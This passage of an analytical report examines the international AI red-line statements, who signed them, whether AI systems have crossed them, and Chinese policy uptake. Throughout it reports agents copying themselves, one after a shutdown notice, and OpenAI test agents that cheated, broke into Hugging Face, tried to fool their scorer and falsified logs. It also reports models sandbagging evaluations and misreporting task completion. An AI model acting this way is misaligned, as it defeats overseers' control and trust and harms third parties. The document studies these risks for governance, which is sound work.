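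These measures are sensible, but they are a different kind of policy from the Beijing list. The Beijing signatories wanted no AI system to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously. The London signatories accepted that systems with advanced attack capabilities existed and would keep appearing, and asked developers to give them to defenders first. This is closer to licensing buyers of explosives, as governments do, than to drawing a red line. The change is less clear for biology. The Beijing weapons line forbids systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The London signatories cited controlled studies in which AI gave "substantial virology uplift" for writing laboratory protocols, compared with the internet alone. Writing a protocol is not the same as designing a weapon, but a regulator applying the Beijing line would have wanted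 to know about this result. The London signatories didn't mention the line.

The London declaration's plans for international institutions were also more modest. The Beijing and Venice statements had proposed making market access depend on compliance with global standards, and the Venice and Shanghai signatories had wanted a new international body. The London declaration includes neither idea. It says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, though each would develop its own capacity to test models. It mentions loss of control only near the end, where it treats the trouble with cyberattacks as a warning about this and other wider risks.

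The signatories ended with an argument that might appeal to people who care more about the AI industry than about its dangers. They thought an AI catastrophe could destroy public trust and waste much of the technology's benefit, just as the Chernobyl disaster still hurts nuclear power even though modern reactors are vastly safer.

The official Chinese translation, which Tsinghua AIR printed above the English, differs from it in a few places. Some damage from cyberattacks "is now likely" in the English but now hard to avoid in the Chinese. The English text puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The differences in the figures look like conversion slips, since Chinese counts in units of ten thousand and a hundred million.

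The footnote on "non-state actors" may matter more. In English the term covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while in Chinese it means actors without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks under contract for an intelligence service would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one.

### Who joined and who left

The IDAIS site lists 31 signatories for Venice and 32 for Shanghai, up from 24 in Beijing. Part of the growth came from the organisers, the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI, who had two signatories in Beijing and five in Venice. The Venice list omits Ya-Qin Zhang, probably by mistake, since he convened the meeting and an IDAIS page on FAR.AI's site marks him as a signatory. Including him would bring Venice to 32 as well.

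The share of signatories from mainland China has been higher at the meetings held in China. It was 4 of 19 at Ditchley, 13 of 24 in Beijing, 11 of 31 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. Only half of the Beijing signatories signed again in Shanghai. Bengio, Yao, Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave are on all four lists, and Ya-Qin Zhang would be the seventh.

The Venice dialogue added the first signatory employed by a leading American developer, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed again in Shanghai. Bowman is a researcher and could not have committed the company to anything. Other new signatories in Venice were closer to rule-making. Sebastian Hallensleben chaired the European committee that writes technical standards for AI, and Ong Chen Hui was a senior official at Singapore's media and technology regulator. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed, but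 she probably had little part in writing the statement because she came on the second day, when the scientists presented it.

The new signatories in Shanghai included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in the United States and advises Elon Musk's xAI. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute that helps set AI standards and test AI systems, also signed. They may be more useful than another chief executive would be, because someone still has to turn the red lines into tests.

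The Shanghai list has no signatories from ByteDance or Zhipu AI, two of the companies that had made the Beijing list notable. ByteDance had none in Venice either, but Zhipu AI's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed there. Yi Zeng, who had signed the first three statements, is not on the Shanghai list. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had no signatories in Beijing but two each in Venice and Shanghai. Its director, Zhou Bowen, attended the Shanghai dialogue but is not listed as a signatory.

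BAAI has co-hosted only the Beijing dialogue. Two of its three signatories there, HongJiang Zhang and Wang Zhongyuan, signed again in Venice, but no BAAI leader is on the Shanghai list. The US added BAAI to its export-control list in March 2025, between those two meetings, but the absence may be unrelated. Hosts have tended to supply signatories, as the Berggruen Institute did in Venice and both Shanghai institutes did in 2025, and BAAI did not host the Shanghai meeting.

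## Have AI systems since crossed the red lines?

Within months of the Beijing dialogue, some openly released AI models could copy themselves, so on a literal reading the first of the five red lines had been crossed by around the end of 2024. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to, so there is a good case that AI systems have also crossed the lines on cyberattacks and power seeking. Weapons and deception are harder to judge, because the decisive test for weapons would be too dangerous to run and the one for deception may be impossible. None of these conclusions holds on every reading of the statement, and several depend on whether a line limits what a system can do or what it does.

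### The Fudan experiments on copying

The best-known evidence on copying comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion). They turned each model into an agent by connecting it to a command line, told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" without explaining how, and did not intervene. A trial succeeded only if a second copy was running at the end and did not depend on the first. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine of ten.

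Neither agent refused in any of the twenty trials. Most of the failures came from clumsy mistakes. In three trials, the Llama agent never worked out what a running copy needs, and it sometimes started a dummy program instead of the model. In another, an agent shut down its own model while trying to clear an obstacle.

The researchers chose open models because a copy of a closed one would not be independent. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 and its copy would both have to send every query to OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could stop both at once. The choice also made the result more surprising, because OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their own, stronger models could complete few of the main steps in replication.

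Two further tests are less alarming than they sound, because the researchers set up the replication in both. In one, they added a small program that told the agent to replicate itself whenever somebody tried to shut it down, and the agent did so before it stopped. In the other, they told the agent to replicate itself and to pass the same instruction on to its copy, and this also worked.

The follow-up came in March 2025. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 open models and quoted the Beijing statement's replication line in full to show why the ability mattered. The task was harder this time. Each agent had to log in to a second machine (a simulated one on the same server), move its own files there, install whatever software was missing and start a copy that could answer a greeting. Eleven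 of the 32 agents managed this at least once in ten trials. (The discussion at the end of the paper has nine, probably left over from an earlier draft.)

The two best agents succeeded in seven out of ten trials. Another agent, built on a 14-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Agents whose models scored higher on a broad benchmark tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect). Pan and colleagues think some models may have had the ability as early as June 2024, three months after the Beijing dialogue.

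### Does an order to copy count as approval?

The main objection to both studies is that the researchers told the agents to copy themselves. The instruction "Replicate yourself" is explicit approval, and the researchers also supplied the machines, tools and login details, which looks a lot like assistance. If the red line forbids only copying that nobody approved or assisted, the main experiments did not cross it.

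But the red line forbids the ability to do this, and testers can hardly measure an ability without asking the agents to use it. The instruction gave the agents a goal but didn't teach them how to reach it, so they would have the same ability outside the test.

The objection about the machines and login details is stronger. Each agent started in a folder that contained its own weights. An open model running on someone's own computer has roughly the same access, so the experiments are fairly realistic for open models. A closed frontier model's weights are stored on company servers that the agent cannot normally read, and the Fudan experiments did not test whether an agent could gain access to them.

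Pan and colleagues did try one case without an order to replicate. They gave the 72-billion-parameter Qwen agent a notice that its developers would permanently shut down and replace the old version of the system because of the risk of self-replication. They asked the agent to analyse the notice and to try to keep the system running and preserve its processes during the upgrade. The agent copied itself to a new server. The researchers attributed this to a conflict between the agent's goals and those of its operators, but that explanation seems strained, since a human technician with the same instructions might well have made a copy too. They also describe only one such trial. Still, nobody had explicitly approved the copy, so this Fudan result comes closest to what the red line describes.

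Stuart Russell suggested a different test in a 2024 article for UNESCO, which the second Fudan paper quotes. He would forbid even unsuccessful attempts at self-replication because they indicate "unacceptable intent". When researchers order the attempt, the intent is theirs, so only the shutdown-notice case would count as crossing the red line under Russell's test.

### What a closed model would still have to do

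In its RepliBench tests of April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, instead divided replication into 20 groups of tasks. These covered everything a system would need to do to spread by itself: get money and computing power, copy its weights off a developer's servers, start the copy, and keep it running. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. With only the hardest version of each task, that fell to 9 groups.

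In these tests, the models could rent computing power and get weights past simple security, but they struggled with the identity checks that some providers require and with setting up copies that would last. In December 2025 the institute reported that the success rate on its replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent. Frontier models have improved a great deal since, so current ones would probably do at least as well.

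RepliBench tests the parts separately and in simulated settings, but a real escape would require a system to complete all of them in a row while defenders tried to stop it. If a system needed four steps and had an independent 80 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all four about 41 per cent of the time. A system can therefore score well on the separate tests and still have a much lower chance of escaping on any one attempt, although repeated attempts would improve its chances.

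AI systems have crossed the replication line if "system" means a model with its tools, and anyone can download a model that has done so. The evidence does not show a crossing if "system" also includes the security around a closed frontier model. In the Hugging Face incident, described below, agents got out of their test environment, but the investigators' main findings do not include any agent copying its own weights.

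### Self-improvement at Anthropic

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had staff there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

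METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Most of the evidence also concerns tasks that, unlike a lot of research, have clear answers.

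METR's more important estimate for the red line is that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of improving its models has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. METR holds this estimate tentatively, but is more confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but generous ratings alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months.

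Supervised acceleration does not cross the line if the line prohibits an action, because Anthropic's managers approve of it and its staff still lead most of the work and supervise the rest. If the line prohibits an ability, the answer depends on what Claude could do without the staff, and its quarter of the work is not enough to establish that. Building a successor of similar or greater ability takes a long chain of decisions. A system that can make most of them may still get stuck on the few it can't, and one person who resolves those is giving real assistance. On the trivial reading, which covers any program that learns from its mistakes, AI systems crossed the line long before the 2024 statement.

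METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how quickly this is changing. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, partly because its own tests had indicated the model could not do research in key fields. But it thought Anthropic had not given adequate evidence for the conclusion, and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

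Cotra (2026) sets out the two parts of that threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company said that it had, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models.

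Anthropic's threshold concerns speed and the Beijing line concerns independence, so a company could cross either one alone. It could reach five times the old speed without crossing the Beijing line if a person approved and helped at every step. That looks like a gap in the Beijing list, because safety tests on one model go out of date sooner when the next arrives faster, even if a person approved the new model. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI without people, less than a year away. Such an extrapolation, from one year of data at one company, could easily be wrong by several years.

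Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers speed up. That reason is reasonable, but withholding the evidence is a serious problem for the Beijing scheme, under which a developer would have to show others that its systems will not cross the line.

### What developers could not rule out

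Most of the evidence on weapons consists of developers saying they are unsure what their models can do. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July, but said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

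A company's announcement that it could not rule out that a model substantially increases someone's ability to design a weapon is weak evidence that the model does so. But the Beijing statement requires developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. By that standard, a company that cannot rule it out has not met the requirement. The companies might reply that their safeguards meet it, since a filter that blocks dangerous answers is as much a part of the system as the model. That is a fair reply for a closed model with good filters, but not for an openly released model, because its users can remove the safeguards.

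Experiments with people have had mixed results. In the spring of 2025, researchers at the non-profit SecureBio and elsewhere found that OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. The London signatories cited studies in which AI helped people to write laboratory protocols. But AI gave no clear advantage when the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of practical laboratory tasks that summer. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance.

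The laboratory result is reassuring about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025. It is less relevant to the red line's ban on helping to "design" weapons, because design happens mostly on paper, where AI has helped most. A regulator who stuck to that wording would have to give the protocols more weight than the failed laboratory work, even though those failures are what actually protect people. The laboratory result would be relevant to the line's additional clause on violating the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which also ban production.

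On the strictest fair reading, AI systems have probably crossed the line for some biology tasks done on paper, but nobody has shown that they have crossed it for a complete weapon. Most of the public research is about biology, so there is much less evidence about nuclear weapons.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some had received impossible tasks, because the test's creators had not realised that certain weaknesses could not be exploited.

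According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. While looking, they noticed traces of other agents, and one of them set up a message board on a system that OpenAI had not intended for messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

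The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours. But they reasoned that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers and fail them for cheating, so most of their later work went into finding a way to fool it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first evening and passed.

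OpenAI learned of its role only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. It found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly a day later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The model that mainly drove the incident was an internal prototype "not intended for release", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It and the other models in the test ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The Beijing lines apply to every AI system, so an unreleased prototype can cross them too.

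The investigation was limited because METR's team had only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI chose which dates it could cover. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were each so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers and that this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. These limits cast little doubt on the main facts, which OpenAI does not dispute.

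### Was the harm serious enough?

The cyberattack line covers attacks that a system can execute "autonomously" and that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The attack on Hugging Face easily meets the first condition, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack only the software in the test and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. A case Anthropic reported in November 2025 is less clear. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so a developer could still have argued that the attack was not autonomous.

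The harm is less clear. The agents took data from Hugging Face and broke into several other services, but neither Forlini's account nor METR's main findings give a figure for financial losses. Investigating and cleaning up must have cost Hugging Face something. The outside investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, but it would be a stretch to count the price of studying the attack as damage. From what is publicly known, it would be hard to show that the losses were serious.

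However, the red line forbids the ability to carry out such an attack, so the losses on this occasion are only indirect evidence. These agents got into a well-known technology company while trying to find out how a test would be marked, and they could probably have done serious damage if that had been their goal. Forlini raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or a hospital. Nobody has shown that these agents could have succeeded against a bank, which is presumably better defended, but the red line is not limited to attacks on banks.

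AI systems appear to have crossed the cyberattack line if it is read as a limit on ability, but the harm done in July has not been shown to reach the threshold. A developer could object that each of the roughly 700 agents involved was a separate "AI system" and that perhaps no single system had the forbidden ability, since METR found that together the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. That reading is weak, because it would let a developer stay within the line by running more copies of a dangerous model.

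### Did the agents seek power?

The same incident is the best evidence on power seeking. As its computing budget ran low, the agent that founded the message board handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The successor sent out hundreds of assignments, and METR estimates that it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received assignments passed parts of them to others and developed rules for who owned a task and who could veto or halt it.

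Agents organising themselves does not by itself cross the red line, which covers only actions that "unduly" increase an AI system's power. But this gain in power was unauthorised, since nobody at OpenAI had agreed to let the agents pool their efforts and nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to let them in. METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

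A sceptic could answer that the agents wanted a passing score and that power had nothing to do with it. Some of them ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to get information for the rest, which is not how one pictures a system grasping for power. Nor did the organisation last. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and activity on the main board fell sharply the next day. (OpenAI has also described a later compromise of its own infrastructure, which METR did not investigate.)

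The sceptic is probably right about the goal, but the worry behind the red line was about power as a means to ordinary ends, such as passing a test. The red line also does not mention motive. These agents crossed it if "unduly" means without authority, but not if it means gaining power that is lasting or large enough to threaten human control. The second reading would serve a regulator poorly, because the regulator could not object until an agent already had such power.

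### Do models mislead the people who test them?

To cross the deception line, a system must "consistently" cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand how able or likely it is to cross the other lines. The Hugging Face agents did some of this. They did extensive research on how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were targeting the automated scorer, but OpenAI's staff would have relied on the same records to find out what had happened, so the falsification could have misled them too.

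OpenAI did misunderstand its agents, and for a week it did not know that they had attacked anyone. The main cause seems to have been inadequate monitoring. The agents discussed their plans openly in written reasoning that OpenAI stored, which is how METR could reconstruct so much. Neither this behaviour nor the 7 per cent figure is close to consistent deception.

Other research comes closer to the wording of the line. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that some leading models deliberately did worse on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. These models were misleading an evaluator about a capability, though arithmetic is not a red line. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported that training had cut covert rule-breaking by the o3 model from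 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. But training also made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested, which may explain some of the improvement. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

A model's behavior can also make it look more capable than it is. In 2024 OpenAI tested o1 on tasks related to replication, and it at first seemed to pass several. When staff read the records, they found that o1 had left out major parts of each task without reporting it, for instance by installing an easier model than the one specified. Pan and colleagues quote this episode, but they also think that earlier tests, including OpenAI's, did not draw out everything the models could do. They could not determine why, because the published reports gave too little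 detail about the tools and task settings. If the tests did fall short, regulators who read the developers' reports misunderstood the models' ability to cross the replication line, and this did not require any model to deceive them.

Published evidence therefore does not show that any AI system has crossed the deception line as written. It does show that some models sometimes mislead evaluators, which makes safety tests less reliable. The lack of evidence of a crossing is less reassuring for this line than for the others, because a system that had crossed it might well hide that.

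| Line | Strongest evidence | Crossed under which reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 11 of 32 open models copied themselves (Pan and colleagues) | Yes, if "system" means the model and its tools; not shown for closed models behind their developers' security |
| Self-improvement | Anthropic's progress about twice as fast, mostly because of AI (METR) | Only if small or supervised improvements count |
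| Weapons | Developers could not rule out meaningful help to novices | Yes, if developers bear the burden of proof; probably for some paper tasks in biology; not shown for a whole weapon |
| Cyberattacks | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face without orders (METR) | Very probably as a limit on ability; serious losses not shown |
| Power seeking | The same agents organised themselves and gained access without permission | Yes, if "unduly" means without authority; no, if the power has to last |
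| Deception | About 7 per cent of transcripts falsified in places (METR) | Not shown, because of the word "consistently" |

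## Did Chinese companies, institutes and regulators take up the red lines?

On 16 March 2024, five days after the Beijing dialogue ended, a group of Chinese legal scholars published their own draft of a national AI law. It would require developers to register "critical AI systems", including foundation models above an unspecified scale, with the government and test them for safety every year. These requirements look a lot like the roadmap the scientists had just signed, but work on the draft must have been under way before the dialogue, since it has 96 articles and runs to about 50 pages in English, according to AI Safety in China.

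The fact that a Chinese document came after the statement doesn't show that the statement influenced it. Stronger evidence would be a citation of the statement, use of its distinctive wording, drafters who worked on both, or an official saying that the statement had mattered. A citation would be the hardest to explain any other way. Shared wording is weaker evidence when the terms were already in use, as "self-replication" and "power seeking" were. Drafters who worked on both would have known about the statement, but a scientist worried enough to sign it might have written the later document anyway.

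Ya-Qin Zhang claimed in the Venice announcement that China's government had drawn on the dialogues' statements. This is the closest thing to official testimony, but Zhang convened the dialogues and named no policy.

### Zhipu AI and ByteDance

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to join. The companies promised to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. This limit is a kind of red line, but each company sets its own.

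The company's founder Tang Jie, who had signed the Venice statement, signed a global call for AI red lines in September 2025. A month later its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. This is surprising from the head of a company trying to build AGI, and it suggests that he didn't sign in Beijing only to be polite to the hosts. The dialogue may have influenced him, since Concordia AI had heard no major concerns about frontier AI from him before it, but he may also just have become more concerned as the models improved.

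Z.ai's published safety work fell short of what its leaders had signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the American non-profit's comparison of leading developers, records "No safety framework publicly found" for the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Of the three, only Z.ai had signed in Seoul, and it was about nine months past the deadline for publishing a framework.

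The best evidence of restraint is from August 2026, when Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The model was nearly as good at hacking as the American ones. Z.ai presented it as useful to defenders and claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers.

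The Beijing line on cyberattacks forbids the ability to carry out serious attacks autonomously, whoever holds the weights, so a delay does not satisfy it. A delay is much closer to the testing and delay that the London signatories had asked for four months earlier, though Z.ai may not have had them in mind. Some American developers were already slowing releases for the same reason. Moonshot, a Chinese developer with no signatory in Beijing, has also curbed its Kimi model's use for cyber offence, according to the October headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Because a company outside the dialogue did much the same thing, the technology or the fear of being blamed for an attack is a likelier cause than the dialogue.

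ByteDance did less in public after Li Hang signed the statement in Beijing, and it did not join the Seoul commitments. Its clearest later step is a new safety department, which Concordia AI reported in October 2026, two and a half years after Li signed. No public evidence connects the department to Li's signature.

### What Chinese companies promised at home

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu AI, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments from China's AI industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, have people attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about how their models work, and research frontier safety.

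These promises are useful, but none of them is a red line. A company could build a system that copied itself and stole from banks without breaking them, provided it had a safety team and had tested the system first. Zhipu AI promised more abroad than at home, because the Seoul commitments required each company to say where it would stop.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which supplied two of the Shanghai signatories, plays a central role in such commitments, according to AI Safety in China. A CAICT report on AI safety discusses "frontier risks" such as models that resist alignment, but it ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, lower than the dialogues do.

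### A framework with thresholds

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the closest thing in China to a working version of the Beijing list. It sets red lines, which mark intolerable risk, and yellow lines, which are early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, and its developer can release it as usual. If a model is between the two lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and should control who has access to it. If a model crosses the red line, development or release has to stop.

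Testers place a model in a zone by asking what it can do, who or what might use that ability to cause harm, and where the model will run. As a simplified example, suppose an agent manages to copy itself to a second machine inside a sealed test. That ability is a warning sign, so the model goes into the yellow zone. To put it in the red zone, the testers would also want a plausible source of harm, such as a tendency to copy itself when someone tries to shut it down, and a setting where the copies could survive, such as one where the agent has access to its own weights and an open internet connection.

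The Beijing signatories would have stopped at the sealed test, because their line forbids the ability itself. The framework is therefore more lenient, which affects the results. In the laboratory's first round of tests, also published in July 2025, no model crossed any red line, though some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication and for strategic deception. Four months earlier, the Fudan researchers had counted 11 models that could copy themselves and treated that ability as serious in itself.

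The laboratory published new tests in February 2026 covering cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. All except persuasion correspond to an item on the Beijing list. Concordia AI also runs a public platform that monitors frontier models. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had passed a key threshold.

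The dialogues probably influenced the framework. In the spring of 2024, Concordia AI summarised all five Beijing lines in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, and wrote that they could give governments a foundation for evaluations and standards. A little over a year later it co-wrote the framework, which is an example of such work. Two people from the laboratory had signed in Venice, where the scientists proposed early-warning thresholds, and the laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue in the month the framework came out. Western developers were using similar thresholds by then, so the dialogues cannot have been the only source.

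Neither organisation can make another developer stop, but the laboratory trains its own models, so it can at least apply the red zone to itself.

### Signatories in China's AI safety association

Several Beijing signatories helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues name Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng among its notable figures. BAAI also belongs to it. Fu Ying is not listed on its website, but she published an article about its launch alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

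CnAISDA clearly meets the test of shared personnel, but it does little that the red lines could have influenced. Its main job is to represent China in talks abroad, and it showed few signs of testing models or setting limits for Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly because it wanted a part in the global conversation. Its role of representing China abroad may also be temporary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expects a new world AI organisation proposed by China to take over that role.

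### The regulators' frameworks

The official documents closest to the Beijing list are the three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which together describe all five of its dangers. They come from TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) appeared on 9 September 2024, six months after the dialogue, and new versions followed in September 2025 and September 2026.

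| Beijing red line | Corresponding risks in the frameworks |
|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | AI that copies itself (1.0); models that recursively improve themselves (3.0) |
| Power seeking | AI that seeks power and outside resources (1.0); models that take permissions and resources without authorisation (3.0) |
| Weapons | Non-experts designing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons (1.0); extremists retrieving knowledge about weapons (2.0) |
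| Cyberattacks | People automating attacks with AI (1.0); agents that decide on and carry out attacks by themselves (3.0) |
| Deception | Models that deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities (3.0) |

Version 2.0 described the catastrophic risks more concretely. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe its advice to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets, and to install "circuit breakers" so that people can stop a system in extreme situations. Version 2.0 also contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, warning that criminals could use them to train malicious ones. The only remedy it proposed was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another.

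TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes several of these dangers as having already happened. Its examples include models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, and a model that broke out of its test environment into real outside systems to improve its score. The last example fits the Hugging Face incident two months earlier. According to the preface, AI is already showing signs of accelerating itself, and people need to watch whether its speed and direction will escape their control.

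The Beijing statement may have influenced version 1.0, since both cover self-replication and power seeking, which were still unusual subjects for a Chinese standards body. However, the stated purpose of version 1.0 was to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched in October 2023, before the dialogue. The passage on deception in version 3.0 cites industry reports, so incidents explain it better than the 2024 statement does.

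The drafters' identities don't settle the question either. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, along with unnamed research institutes and companies. No Beijing signatory worked at either of the named bodies. A better link is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who attended the Shanghai dialogue and chairs a new standards group on AI safety, apparently TC260's. AI Safety in China reported that at the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". This link could shape future standards, but it comes too late to explain the first two frameworks.

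### Is anything forbidden?

The Beijing statement lists things no AI system should do, whereas the TC260 frameworks describe what AI systems might do and recommend countermeasures. None of the frameworks' three versions is binding. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in a China Daily interview, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), that version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark, which regulators may follow when they supervise companies.

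In the Chinese text of the interview, reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the state television interviewer says that version 3.0 names prohibited acts and draws "red lines", especially for downloading and using open-source models. These red lines limit what people do with a model rather than what the model can do, and they are still part of a guidance document.

Version 3.0 comes closest to the Beijing idea of red lines in its statement of principles, where TC260 promises to study "consensus" rules for catastrophic AI risks and to always keep AI under human control. The promise to study these rules suggests that they do not exist yet.

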